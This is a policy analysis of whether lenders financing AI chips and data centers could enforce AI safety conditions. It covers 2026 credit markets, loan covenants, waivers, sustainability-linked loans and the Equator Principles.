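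Several investment firms turned deals down. Infobae reports that Ares Management ruled out chip loans because its chief executive did not know how to estimate how quickly the chips would lose value. Carlyle passed on several recent deals. KKR avoided data centers in remote places, which would be hard to reuse after the lease ended, and a hedge fund rejected a project because the tenant could leave if construction ran more than three months late. These objections all concern repayment, but they show that lenders will reject a deal over the terms of a lease. A safety condition would require the same willingness to refuse.

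Other lenders stayed but charged more. A Morgan Stanley strategist said that the best-rated data center bonds yielded less than 5% in early 2026 and about 7% by the autumn. Bloomberg counted at least 18 data center financings with yields of 10% or more, including a $5 billion loan to Volta Infrastructure at over 11%. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) report in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* that the loan was for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway and came with a provision about credit ratings. Nervous lenders can therefore get new terms as well as higher rates, at least when the terms protect their money.

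A chart in Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) shows global AI debt issuance falling from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. This probably exaggerates the change, because a few huge deals can dominate a month. Anthropic's $34.5 billion chip financing came in June and would make up nearly a third of that month's total if the chart counts it.

The pullback affected some borrowers much more than others. CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* reports a Reuters analysis of how much spreads widened over the three months to early December. A spread is the extra yield investors demand over a safe benchmark. If a company's spread rises by one percentage point, borrowing $1 billion costs it about $10 million more a year.

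| Borrower | Rise in spread over three months (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 |
| Black Pearl Compute, which leases a data center to Amazon | 0.61 |
| Data center projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | 5.57 |

The figures for Oracle, CoreWeave and the groups of borrowers are medians. They reflect the prices at which investors trade existing bonds, so a wider spread raises a company's costs only when it borrows again. CoreWeave has said it plans to avoid unsecured borrowing at current yields through 2027.

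Hyperscalers had sold $296 billion of bonds in 2026 by mid-November, by Goldman Sachs' count, more than the $250 billion the bank had forecast for the full year. Goldman raised its 2027 forecast to $440 billion. The Bank of England expects the 2026 total to exceed $305 billion, or about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

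The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is now more likely to spread to others, though it finds that spillovers between markets have so far been limited. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* adds that the Bank has seen some private credit funds become choosier about AI deals, and that stress at one company can make it harder to finance similar projects. An AI developer could therefore lose access to credit because another company missed a payment. Safety conditions would have less influence if developers thought their access to credit depended mainly on events they couldn't control.

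### Epoch AI's case that money is not the limit

In August, before the pullback, Epoch AI argued that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of AI computing power. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors still committed nearly $50 billion in debt financing for its chips and buildings, much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026.

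Epoch AI concludes that a developer needs to be able to promise rent and to have a supplier willing to back part of the debt, but doesn't need enough cash to buy its own computing power. Revenue growth makes the promise of rent more credible. Anthropic's annual revenue rate had passed $47 billion by May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Epoch AI also expects early deals to build a record of repayment, which would bring in more investors and make later deals larger and cheaper.

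The case already had a weakness before the autumn, because the financings Epoch AI studied had closed with help from Broadcom and Google, two of the richest companies in the technology industry. Those financings are little evidence of what would have happened if either company had refused.

Given the pullback, the expectation that credit would become cheaper currently looks wrong. The SpaceX financing was larger than Anthropic's, but its main $25.17 billion tranche yields 8.259%, according to TechRadar's *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing*. Anthropic's $24 billion A2 tranche, the larger of the two that Broadcom backs, pays 5.75%. Part of the gap exists because no supplier guaranteed SpaceX's notes and because government borrowing costs had risen. But Volta's rate of over 11% and the rise in borrowing costs on the best-rated data center bonds also suggest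 that credit is not getting cheaper.

The pullback also tests whether investors will lend against a developer's own promise without a guarantor, and Epoch AI's argument has held up well on this point. In the same month that Reuters reported the pullback, demand for SpaceX's notes exceeded the amount on offer. SpaceX's junior notes yield 8.36%, slightly less than the 8.5% on Anthropic's unsupported junior tranche in the summer. This shows that lenders were still willing to make enormous loans for AI chips, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic or OpenAI could have done the same in November, because SpaceX has other businesses, such as rockets.

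Guarantees may reassure lenders less than they used to. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng, a Vietnamese daily, reports that banks now examine AI loans more closely even when companies such as Google guarantee them. It also reports that Société Générale and two large Japanese banks are more cautious about data centers. One of the Japanese banks, Mitsubishi UFJ, helped lead the Vantage loans.

Epoch AI's central claim concerns the near term, and a few bad months can't refute it. Anthropic's lenders had committed their money before the pullback, so a serious test will come when a developer needs its next large financing and can't find a guarantor. The claim also leaves open how much leverage lenders have, because each developer could rely on a few institutions even if money is plentiful overall.

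### What a higher rate would cost Anthropic

The tranches of Anthropic's chip financing give a rough price for going without support. The $4.5 billion B tranche, which Broadcom does not back, pays 8.5%, or 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 tranche. If investors had demanded the B rate on all $24 billion of A2, the extra interest would have been:

$24 billion × 2.75% = $660 million a year

Anthropic would have paid this extra cost through higher rent. It equals about 1.4% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $47 billion. If the SPV repaid the A2 tranche in five equal yearly instalments, the extra cost would shrink each year with the debt and total about $2 billion over the life of the loan.

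Judged by revenue, Anthropic could easily afford to do without Broadcom's support, but revenue overstates what it has available for extra interest. Anthropic first has to pay for staff, electricity and other computing power, so $660 million would be a much larger share of any profit. The $47 billion is also a rate based on recent sales, which could fall while the rent stayed the same.

The 8.5% rate may be wrong for such a large loan. Epoch AI points out that the B investors are repaid last and also lack Broadcom's support, so the 2.75-point gap overstates the value of the support alone. But $24 billion of unsupported debt is harder to sell than $4.5 billion, and the last few billion might have needed a much higher rate. SpaceX's main tranche is a useful check because it is also senior, is about the same size and has no guarantor. At its 8.259% yield, the extra interest on A2 would be about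 $602 million a year.

The comparison also assumes that Anthropic would get the money on time. Suppose its new chips would support $10 billion of sales a year, and losing a lender delayed the chips by three months. Anthropic would forgo $2.5 billion of sales, nearly four times the extra interest for a year. A lender who can cause a delay may therefore have more leverage than one who can only raise Anthropic's borrowing costs. This favors lenders who join early and whose share is hard to replace quickly.

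Most of the $660 million reflects what Broadcom contributed, so it is a better measure of Broadcom's bargaining power than of Apollo's or Blackstone's. If Apollo had asked for a safety condition and another fund had offered the same amount at 5.85% without one, taking the other offer would have cost Anthropic an extra $24 million a year.

### Who could replace a lender that refused

Insurance can help a lender that has reached its limit to lend again. Barclays has bought credit insurance on its AI loans, and more than 70 insurers now offer such cover for project finance. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that a bank typically insures 20% to 50% of a loan and pays the insurer 50% to 70% of what it expects to earn on that part. For example, if a bank expects to earn $20 million a year on a loan and insures 40% of it, it pays the insurer $4 million to $5.6 million of the $8 million it expects from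 the insured part. The bank keeps most of its income and has room for more loans. Insurance can therefore loosen limits like those that stopped the Abilene lenders, and can do so within months, but it would not remove a lender's objection to a developer's conduct.

Suppliers can replace some of what lenders provide. In October, Chuang and Liu reported for Bloomberg on chip loans in Asia to GMI Cloud and Zankore, two companies that rent out computing power. Nvidia promised to buy any computing power they could not sell, in return for a share of their revenue. A promise like this makes cautious banks willing to lend, but it doesn't give the project cash at the start. If every lender refused, the supplier would have to provide the money itself or wait to be paid for its chips.

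Companies can also sell shares, as Oracle planned to do. Share buyers don't need regular repayments, so a developer can raise money this way before it makes a profit. But existing owners have to give up part of the company. AI shares and bonds have fallen together since October, so owners would have to give up a larger part to raise the same amount, at the moment when companies most need an alternative to debt.

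Governments may lend or invest when private lenders won't. Chuang and Liu quote a finance lawyer, Eric Tan, who thinks that "sovereign support may come into play" for chip financing. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments, could provide some of the missing money, though a government might attach its own conditions. China's central bank is already encouraging banks to lend more to AI companies, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng.

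In November, after the United States announced new licensing rules for advanced chips, many lenders paused loans because of who would use the computing power. The loans, worth billions of dollars, were for Asian data centers that serve the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs* reports that one bank dropped a $372 million loan and that others delayed deals while they worked out what the rules meant. The lenders held back at the same time because the same law threatened all of them. A voluntary safety policy would not create that shared fear. Even with the new rules, The Straits Times does not expect the projects to stop. Chinese banks might replace the missing money, but they could not issue the export licences.

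### Which borrowers a refusal would hurt most

Neoclouds are the most exposed to a lender's refusal. They spend heavily on chips before customers pay, and many have no large, older business to fall back on. CoreWeave spent $30.65 billion on equipment and buildings in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*. One of its bonds yielded 18% in late November, and the price of insuring its debt implied a more than 70% chance of default within five years. Nebius, another neocloud, could not complete a planned bond sale in September.

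Yet both companies could still borrow against particular assets. Nebius got a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup in October. CoreWeave's bankers were discussing a rate of 7% to 7.5% on a $4.5 billion loan for chips that will serve Meta, and investors had already shown interest in the full amount. These investors were relying largely on Meta's contract. A neocloud with a good customer can borrow even in a bad market, and its lenders would be reluctant to upset that customer with a safety condition.

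AI laboratories, meaning companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic whose main business is developing models, come next. Their revenue is growing quickly and suppliers want to help them, but their building plans cost far more than they earn in profit. Few could replace a $30 billion financing with their own cash. OpenAI's position is harder to judge because much of its exposure to lenders comes through Oracle. A bank that refuses to lend to Oracle can delay OpenAI's access to computing power without dealing with OpenAI. SpaceX belongs somewhere between the laboratories and the hyperscalers because it has other income but still relied on outside investors for $44 billion of chips.

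The large hyperscalers depend least on lenders. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft can pay for much of their building from cash, and investors still buy their bonds for only slightly higher yields. Oracle is an exception, because its debts are large compared with the cash it generates. The others could also become more vulnerable if expectations for AI revenue fell. The Bank of England puts hyperscalers' total exposure at more than $4 trillion, and Citadel Securities, a trading firm, has warned that even the biggest companies could suffer because they back so many projects. For now, if some bond investors asked Meta for a safety condition, it would probably sell its bonds to others who didn't.

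This order makes it harder for lenders to influence AI developers. Meta is easy to reach through a bond contract but doesn't much need any particular lender. Neoclouds badly need lenders but often don't train the models. Lenders are better placed to influence Anthropic and SpaceX, which both sign leases for their chips and rely on outside money for them.

Even with these two companies, a lender could require conditions only if it were hard to replace, and few lenders are. Ares refused to make chip loans, and SpaceX's deal went ahead without it. Apollo may be an exception, because it led Anthropic's chip financing, co-led SpaceX's, and lent to Meta's Hyperion project. A developer could probably find another fund to buy Apollo's share of the notes. But finding another firm able to organise a loan of more than $30 billion might take months, and a developer in a hurry might accept a modest condition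 to avoid the wait.

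## What loan agreements can require and how lenders enforce them

If a developer in a hurry accepted a modest safety condition, the lenders would still have to enforce it, and their power to do so changes over the life of a loan. We can see this in the earlier example of a property company's SPV that borrows $700 million from banks to build a $1 billion data center.

### Before and during construction

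The banks begin with due diligence, the investigation a lender does before it commits. They look at the permits, the power supply, the budget and the tenant's finances. According to Mondaq, they also study whether the lease is enforceable and when the tenant can end it. Because the banks have no obligation to the property company at this point, they can ask about anything, including how the tenant tests its AI models, and decline to lend if they dislike the answer.

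Once the banks sign the loan agreement, they have to lend as long as the borrower meets the conditions precedent, which are things that must be true, or that the borrower must deliver, before a lender has to pay out money. Some, such as a signed lease, apply only to the first payment, while others apply to every payment. With each request for money, the borrower typically has to show that construction is on schedule and repeat its representations, which are statements of fact such as "the borrower holds every permit it needs". If a representation is false, the banks can usually withhold the payment.

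Lenders have already tied loan payouts to an AI developer's contract. In July 2025, two CoreWeave subsidiaries took out a loan that they repay from a computing contract with OpenAI. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) changed the loan that December to require an officer of the borrower to certify something about the terms of OpenAI's order before each new payout. CoreWeave blacked out what the officer certifies, which probably concerns money or delivery dates, but lenders could use the same mechanism for a safety condition. However, the officer certifies only what the borrower actually knows, so a borrower that asked OpenAI nothing could still sign honestly.

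Lenders' right to stop paying out a loan gives them the most leverage early in construction. Suppose the property company has spent $300 million of its own money, the banks have paid out $100 million, and the site would sell for $150 million. If the banks stop, they can recover everything. A year later, they have paid out $500 million, and the unfinished building would sell for $300 million. They would lose $200 million by stopping, while lending the last $200 million would give them a finished building with a tenant as collateral. The property company would lose its whole investment if they stopped, so it still takes the threat seriously, but it knows the banks don't want to stop. Once the banks have paid out the full loan, they have no more payments to withhold.

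With chip loans, the threat to stop funding can stay credible for longer, because racks that have already been delivered work without the later ones. Anthropic's lenders, for example, pay in about 16 stages, so they could stop after the eighth and still hold usable equipment.

### From a broken promise to a default

After the money is out, lenders rely on covenants. A covenant is a borrower's promise, lasting for the life of the debt, to do or not do something. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, describe three kinds:

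- Affirmative covenants require actions, such as paying taxes, maintaining equipment, sending accounts to the lender and obeying the law.
- Negative covenants forbid actions, such as selling major assets or changing the nature of the business.
- Financial covenants set limits on accounting measures, such as debt or income.

The promise to obey the law could matter for AI safety even if no lender asks for a safety condition. If a law required safety tests and the borrower skipped them, the borrower would also break its promise to the lender. But that promise normally covers only the borrower's own conduct, so an SPV that owns a building would not break it if its tenant ignored a law on AI models.

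A common financial covenant sets a minimum ratio of a borrower's income to its debt payments. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reports that a CoreWeave unit must maintain a ratio of at least 1.35, which means $135 million of available income for every $100 million of debt payments due in the same period. The SPV in the example collects $120 million in rent and owes $90 million in debt payments each year. Its ratio is about 1.33 even before deducting running costs, so it would fail this test.

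Lenders learn of most breaches from the borrower's own reports. A loan usually requires quarterly financial reports, and lenders can ask for more. CoreWeave's December amendment added monthly updates for six months and required the borrower to make reasonable efforts to have an on-site construction consultant confirm them.

Many covenants then allow a cure period, a fixed time in which the borrower can fix the problem. A shortage of money is fairly easy to cure, because the borrower's owner can add cash. Under the amended CoreWeave loan, the money the borrower bills or receives over three months must be at least 85% of what it had projected. If it had projected $300 million and managed only $240 million, its owner could add $15 million to reach the $255 million minimum. The lenders allowed unlimited use of these cures until late October 2026, and use in no more than three months out of any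 four after that.

If the borrower doesn't cure the breach and the lenders don't excuse it, the breach becomes an event of default. The loan agreement lists these events, and any of them entitles lenders to stop funding, demand the whole debt at once (called acceleration) or take the collateral. If the borrower can't pay, the lenders can seize the building and sell it. They often also hold a pledge of the SPV's shares, which lets them take over the company with its lease intact.

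### Why most breaches end in renegotiation

Lenders rarely go that far. In the earlier example, acceleration would force a sale that left the lenders $200 million short. If the SPV had missed a financial test but the tenant was still paying rent, the lenders would do better to keep collecting payments. They can grant a waiver, which excuses the breach, and ask for something in return. The right to accelerate is useful mainly as a threat in that negotiation.

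Nini and colleagues describe a typical case. In 2005 Digital Generation Systems, an American company, had too much debt to meet one of its covenants. Its lenders waived the breach but cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, raised its interest rate by one percentage point and halved the amount it could spend on equipment and other long-lived assets. The company was not close to bankruptcy, and its cash flow was strong the following year.

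The same thing happens in AI finance. CoreWeave broke several terms of a $7.6 billion loan and had to ask Blackstone, its largest lender, to amend the terms and waive the defaults, according to TipRanks' *CoreWeave triggered defaults after violating terms of loan, FT says*. CoreWeave renegotiated the OpenAI-related loan before any default. Reuters' *CoreWeave Amends Credit Agreement to Ease Liquidity and Covenant Terms* (2026) reports that the changes brought the loan into line with expected delivery schedules. The lenders lowered the borrower's minimum cash balance and postponed the first test of its income against its debt payments, and they gained the new reports and the new payout condition.

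Renegotiation is a serious problem for safety conditions because lenders set the price of a waiver. Suppose the SPV's loan required its tenant to test each new AI model before release, and the tenant skipped a test. The banks could excuse the breach for a fee of 0.25% of the $700 million loan, or $1.75 million, which would leave them better off and the model still untested.

### How breaches change what companies do

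Companies that break financial covenants are usually doing badly, and companies doing badly often cut investment even without a breach. In *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, Chava and Roberts (2008) tried to separate the effect of the breach from the effect of poor performance by using the sharp thresholds in loan agreements. If a company has promised to keep its net worth above $1 billion, it is in breach at $0.95 billion but not at $1.05 billion, though its business is much the same in both cases. A sudden change in behavior at the threshold is therefore probably due to the breach. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

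Chava and Roberts followed US companies between 1994 and 2005. Loans to 1,100 of them required a minimum net worth, and loans to 499 required a minimum ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts. About a third of the companies in each group broke the covenant at some point. After a breach, quarterly investment fell by about 1% of the company's capital, a 13% drop from its previous level. The result was nearly the same when Chava and Roberts looked only at companies close to the threshold.

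The drop in investment varied widely around the average. It was 2.3% of capital at companies with a single lender, but only 0.3% at companies that had borrowed from a large syndicate. It was 1.7% where the company had no history with its lender and 0.2% where the two had worked together for a long time. Chava and Roberts think lenders intervene most where managers are most likely to waste money, and that large syndicates tend to lend to companies where this is less likely. Another possible explanation is that large groups of lenders find it harder to agree on what to demand. If so, the group of more than 50 lenders to Vantage's data centers would have less influence than one determined fund.

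Lenders can also limit spending directly. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2006), in *Creditor Control Rights and Firm Investment Policy*, read 3,720 bank loan agreements made with 1,931 US public companies between 1996 and 2005. They found that 32% capped the company's capital spending, and the version published in 2009 gives the same figure. After a company broke a financial covenant, its next loan was 14 percentage points more likely to include a cap.

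The caps seem to have worked. The researchers compared the cap in 483 agreements with what each company then spent. Nearly 30% of companies spent just under the limit, by no more than 1% of their assets, while only 10% spent just over it. Among companies with a new cap, almost half had spent more than the limit in the year before it was imposed, and fewer than 10% did afterwards. This is the most encouraging result for safety conditions because it shows that companies will follow a lender's direct instruction about how to run the business.

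Lenders may even influence who runs the company. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012), the published version of the governance study, found that between 10% and 20% of US nonfinancial public companies reported breaking a financial covenant each year from 1996 to 2008. In the 2009 working paper, the chance that a company forced out its chief executive in a given quarter was about 1.5% before a breach, more than 3% in the quarter of the breach and about 4% in the next. The companies also hired more turnaround specialists. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for company performance, but they inferred the lenders' role mostly from the timing and from conversations with lenders and lawyers, because private pressure on a board leaves few records.

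### Why safety conditions may work less well

In all of these studies, the lenders were protecting their own money. A company that invests less and keeps more cash is more likely to repay, so lenders had a reason to insist on both. But a company that delays an AI model for safety testing may earn less and become less likely to repay. If a company broke a safety condition, its lenders might use their new bargaining power to get more collateral or a higher interest rate instead of enforcing the condition.

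The companies in the studies were also in a weak position. A financial breach usually comes after a bad year, when a company would struggle to find another lender. But an AI developer could break a safety promise while its revenue was growing fast and other lenders were willing to fund it. It could then repay the loan early and borrow elsewhere, perhaps at little extra cost.

The borrowers in Chava and Roberts' samples were also much smaller. Their median loan was $20 million to $25 million, less than a thousandth the size of Anthropic's chip financing. A lender to a small company can often threaten its survival. Nobody has shown that lenders to a company the size of Meta could change its investment plans by 13%.

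Accounting also makes financial covenants easier to check. Chava and Roberts chose to study net worth covenants partly because accountants measure net worth in a standard way. Lenders have to define even "debt" in each contract because it can mean several things. They would need a far longer definition of "a serious safety failure," and they could not rely on an auditor's report to determine whether one had happened.

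Lenders have grown less tolerant of covenants that cause needless breaches. Griffin, Nini and Smith found in *Losing Control?* that the share of US public companies reporting a financial covenant breach fell by nearly 70% over two decades. They describe covenant design as a trade-off between missing companies in trouble and raising false alarms about healthy ones. About half of the decline came from fewer false alarms. Lenders loosened the tests partly because syndicates had become larger and more varied as more nonbanks joined them, which made each unnecessary renegotiation more expensive.

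Safety conditions could produce many false alarms because serious failures are rare. Suppose lenders receive 1,000 safety reports, of which 10 come from developers with a serious problem. A test that catches 8 of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 would raise about 58 alarms, about 50 of them false. Lenders who had to vote on each alarm might soon stop taking them seriously. They might be more patient if they thought a single missed failure could bankrupt the developer.

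### Bank loans, private credit and bonds

The covenant studies mainly cover bank loans. Their term for these, "private credit agreements", does not mean private credit in the sense used here. Bonds usually contain fewer and looser covenants. Nini and colleagues found explicit limits on investment in 32% of loans, and they cite earlier research that found such limits in fewer than 5% of public bonds.

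Loans and bonds also differ in when a financial covenant applies. A bank loan usually has maintenance covenants, which the borrower must meet at every test date, typically each quarter. A bond usually has incurrence covenants, which apply only when the company takes a particular step, such as borrowing more. So a bond issuer whose finances worsen may not be in breach as long as it avoids that step. CoreWeave has bonds that restrict dividends, asset sales and mergers, but with many exceptions.

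| | Bank loan | Private credit loan | Corporate bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenants | Usually detailed, with regular financial tests | Negotiated for each deal, so they can be strict or loose | Usually few, with tests tied to particular steps |
| Who can waive most breaches | Usually lenders with more than half of the debt, sometimes two-thirds | Often a similar vote, but one fund may hold enough to decide | Usually holders of more than half of the bonds |
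| Ease of changing terms | Moderate, through a bank that acts as agent for the group | Easy with one or two lenders | Difficult, because the company must find and persuade many holders |
| Money left to withhold after signing | Often | Often | Rarely |

Loose covenants can still affect what a company does. *High-Yield Debt Covenants and Their Real Effects* (Bräuning, Ivashina and Ozdagli, 2023) found that investment by riskier companies fell suddenly when they crossed the threshold in an incurrence covenant, even though their owners kept control and lenders gained no right to demand repayment. The restrictions applied automatically. A similar design might suit a safety condition in Meta's bonds, because the condition could take effect without thousands of bondholders having to organise first.

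Private credit may be the best place to negotiate an unusual term, since Mondaq lists tailored covenants among private credit's attractions for borrowers. But borrowers mostly want looser terms, so a fund that added safety conditions would lose some of its appeal to them.

Voting rules matter as much as the wording of a condition. If lenders with half of the debt can waive a breach, they can outvote a lender with 30% that cares about AI safety. Loan agreements normally require unanimous consent only for basic changes, such as reducing the amount owed or delaying repayment, so that lender would need a separate veto, as some lenders already have for commercial terms.

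CoreWeave's December amendment gave a veto of this kind to the two lead arrangers, Morgan Stanley and Mitsubishi UFJ. The borrower needs their consent, which they can't unreasonably withhold, before it agrees to material changes in its main contracts. Those contracts almost certainly include the one with OpenAI. If that contract contained a safety promise by OpenAI, either arranger could stop CoreWeave from dropping it, even if the other lenders didn't care.

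### When lenders pass on the risk

Each arranger keeps its veto only while it holds more than half of its original share of the loan. An arranger that began with 20%, for example, must keep more than 10%. The borrower can ask for written confirmation at any time, and an arranger that doesn't provide it within one business day loses the veto. The rule makes sense because a bank that has sold most of its loan has less reason to care what happens to the borrower.

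A bank that sells most of a loan has less financial reason to monitor the borrower. Suppose a bank holds a $500 million loan and spends $1 million a year on monitoring, which reduces its expected losses by $5 million a year. If the bank sells 90% of the loan, monitoring still costs it $1 million a year but saves it only $500,000. The buyers receive most of the benefit, but each may hold too little of the loan to justify paying for monitoring on its own.

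Insurance has a similar effect if the insurer pays most of the bank's losses. The insurer could take over the monitoring, though it would have to rely on the bank to use any rights in the loan agreement. An insured bank could prefer a default to a long renegotiation, because the policy may pay only after a default.

AI loans are becoming easier to sell. In May 2026 CoreWeave closed a $3.1 billion loan that the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) calls the first publicly syndicated financing of its kind. The firm says investors will be able to trade the loan. Financing chips this way brings in more lenders and probably makes chips easier to finance. It also makes future waivers harder to negotiate than when CoreWeave could turn to Blackstone, and lets worried lenders sell their share of the loan instead of negotiating, as SpaceX's noteholders can.

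Still, a few banks arrange these loans repeatedly. Mitsubishi UFJ helped lead CoreWeave's 2025 loan, CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan in 2026 and the financing of Vantage's data centers for OpenAI. It and Morgan Stanley were also lead arrangers of an $8.5 billion loan that CoreWeave (2026) signed in March. A bank that expects to arrange more loans has a reason to protect its reputation even after it has sold most of a loan it arranged.

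### Loans with a sustainability target

Lenders already attach non-financial conditions to some data center loans, known as sustainability-linked loans. The interest rate falls if the borrower meets environmental or social targets, and may rise if it misses them. The borrower can normally spend the money on anything, whereas a green loan pays for a particular project with environmental benefits.

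AirTrunk, an Asia-Pacific data center company, turned its corporate loan into a sustainability-linked loan in 2021. According to AirTrunk's *Financing the Future*, the A$2.1 billion loan was the first tied to how efficiently data centers used power in operation, rather than to the efficiency they were designed for. AirTrunk now has A$18 billion of such financing, covering all of its debt. AirTrunk's targets also cover water use, renewable energy and equal pay for men and women. Banks, independent reviewers and auditors help set the targets or check the results.

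The efficiency target works well in a contract because it is a simple ratio. Power usage effectiveness is a data center's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use, and an auditor can check both numbers with meters. Venkataraman (2026), in *Sustainable debt finds a niche in data centers*, puts the world average at about 1.54. At that ratio, cooling and other equipment use 54 megawatt-hours for every 100 the computers use. Even this measure can mislead. Cooling systems that save water often use more electricity, so a careful operator in a dry region may score worse. AI safety has no measure as simple or as widely accepted.

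A target changes behavior only if the borrower would otherwise have missed it. Venkataraman notes that Germany is requiring new data centers to reach a ratio of 1.2 or lower, so a loan target of 1.3 would add nothing there. Efficiency also lowers electricity bills, so AirTrunk has a reason to improve even without loan targets. AirTrunk says that each refinancing has brought tougher targets, but it doesn't compare its progress with a similar company whose loans had none. Its record shows that lenders and borrowers can agree on non-financial targets and check them, but it is weaker evidence that the loans caused the improvements.

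The size of the rate change matters too, because a small discount saves little money even on a large loan. AirTrunk's case study gives no figure for its savings, but CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan can serve as an example. It carries a margin of 2.25 percentage points over a benchmark rate, according to The Energy Mag. If CoreWeave has borrowed the full amount, the margin costs it about $191 million a year, and a discount of 0.05 points for meeting a safety target would save it $4.25 million a year. If testing and delays to meet the target cost $50 million a year, the discount would have to be about 0.59 points to cover them. For comparison, Chava and Roberts found in earlier work that companies paid about 0.46 to 0.73 points more on new loans after a financial breach.

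The lower interest rate may not be the main reason to take such a loan, however. AirTrunk pays what it saves in interest into a fund for education, conservation and other social projects, so the lower rate doesn't raise its profits. It says the loans have improved its reputation and helped it win business. It also ties 80% of executive bonuses to sustainability outcomes, which may affect its managers more than a small change in the interest rate. An AI developer might agree to a safety-linked loan for similar reasons, and the independent checks could be useful even if the discount were tiny.

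If a loan's interest rate rises when the borrower misses a target, the lenders earn more from a miss. They might therefore prefer a target that the borrower will probably miss but can afford to miss. Sending the extra interest to an outside fund would remove this incentive, but it would also give the lenders less reason to check whether the borrower met the target.

The right to stop funding is far more powerful than a small price change. In the earlier Anthropic example, a three-month delay to new chips cost $2.5 billion in sales, nearly 600 times the $4.25 million discount. But lenders would hesitate to stop funding over a late report or a minor lapse, and they lose that right once they have paid out the full loan. They could apply a price change to a small breach without a dispute, and keep applying it until the borrower repays the loan.

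## The Equator Principles and data centers

The Equator Principles affect many more borrowers than AirTrunk's sustainability targets, which apply only to AirTrunk's loans. Each lender that adopts the Principles becomes an Equator Principles Financial Institution (EPFI) and promises to use the same environmental and social procedure for every large project it finances. Because the Principles already apply to some data center loans, anyone who wants lenders to set common conditions on AI safety is likely to consider them first.

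### How the Principles began

By the early 2000s, environmental groups were campaigning against banks that financed dams, mines and pipelines. The banks had no common standard for judging such projects, but the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, had its own rules. In 2003 ten banks launched the Equator Principles, modelled on the IFC's rules. *Banking on Sustainability*, a history of the Principles, names Citigroup, Barclays, ABN AMRO and Royal Bank of Scotland among the banks that gathered in Washington to announce them.

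The founding banks agreed to sort projects by the IFC's risk categories and to evaluate each project's environmental assessment against World Bank and IFC guidelines. They also agreed that a borrower must follow its environmental management plan to keep its loan in good standing. Because they copied the IFC, the banks didn't have to negotiate with each other over how much pollution to allow. Lenders who wanted AI safety conditions would find it harder to start, because no development bank has spent years lending under AI safety rules that other lenders could copy.

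The Principles grew slowly. According to the Equator Principles website, the 2006 version lowered the minimum project cost from $50 million to $10 million. The 2013 version added some corporate loans, and the 2020 version added some refinancing, along with assessments of climate risk and human rights. *The Equator Principles*, a paper for a United Nations inquiry into sustainable finance, counts 83 EPFIs by December 2015. A safety standard that spread this slowly, from 10 lenders to 83 in twelve years, would miss most of the AI borrowing that banks now forecast.

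### From risk category to covenant

The current version of the Equator Principles, EP4 (2020), covers five kinds of financing for new projects and expansions of existing ones.

| Type of financing | When EP4 applies |
|---|---|
| Advice on project finance | The project costs at least $10 million |
| Project finance | The project costs at least $10 million |
| Corporate loan for a project | Most of the loan relates to a project that the borrower controls, the loan lasts at least two years, and both the whole loan and the EPFI's own share are at least $50 million |
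| Bridge loan of less than two years | The borrower intends to replace it with project finance or a corporate loan that would qualify |
| Refinancing or purchase of a project | The original financing followed the Principles, the project has not changed materially, and it is still unfinished |

The hypothetical SPV borrows $700 million to build a $1 billion data center, which is 100 times the cost threshold. An EPFI in its syndicate would first categorize the project by its potential harm. Category A is for significant harm that is diverse, irreversible or unprecedented. Category B is for limited harm that is mostly local and reversible, and Category C is for little or no harm.

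The borrower then has to assess the risks to the lender's satisfaction. A Category A project needs a full environmental and social impact assessment, as do some in Category B. Any project expected to emit more than 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year also needs a study of climate risk and of lower-emission alternatives. A data center drawing about 29 megawatts around the clock would reach that level on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and large AI campuses draw hundreds of megawatts.

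Next, the borrower writes a management plan for the problems it has found. For example, if the backup generators would be too loud for a nearby school, the plan might commit the borrower to building a sound barrier. If the project would still fall short of the applicable standard, the borrower and the lender agree on an action plan to close the gap. The borrower also has to consult affected communities and workers and give them a way to complain.

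A consultant with no direct tie to the borrower reviews all this work for Category A and some Category B projects. These projects also need independent monitoring for the life of the loan.

Covenants in the loan agreement make the plans binding. The borrower promises to obey local environmental and social law. For Category A and B projects, it also promises to follow its management and action plans in all material respects, report at least once a year, and, where applicable, close the site properly. If the borrower breaks a covenant, the EPFI works with it on a remedy. If the borrower still hasn't complied after an agreed grace period, the EPFI may, but need not, declare an event of default.

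Under the Equator Principles, lenders don't have to define unacceptable harm in the loan agreement, because the borrower is in breach if it doesn't follow its own plan. A lender could set safety conditions for an AI developer in the same way, by asking for a plan and having a reviewer check whether the developer followed it. However, a developer could comply fully with a weak plan, so the result would depend on how demanding the lender and the consultant were when they approved it.

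### Lighter rules in rich countries

In most countries, a project must meet the IFC's Performance Standards, which cover subjects such as labor, pollution, community health and land acquisition. In a "Designated Country", the basic requirement is to comply with the country's own environmental and social laws.

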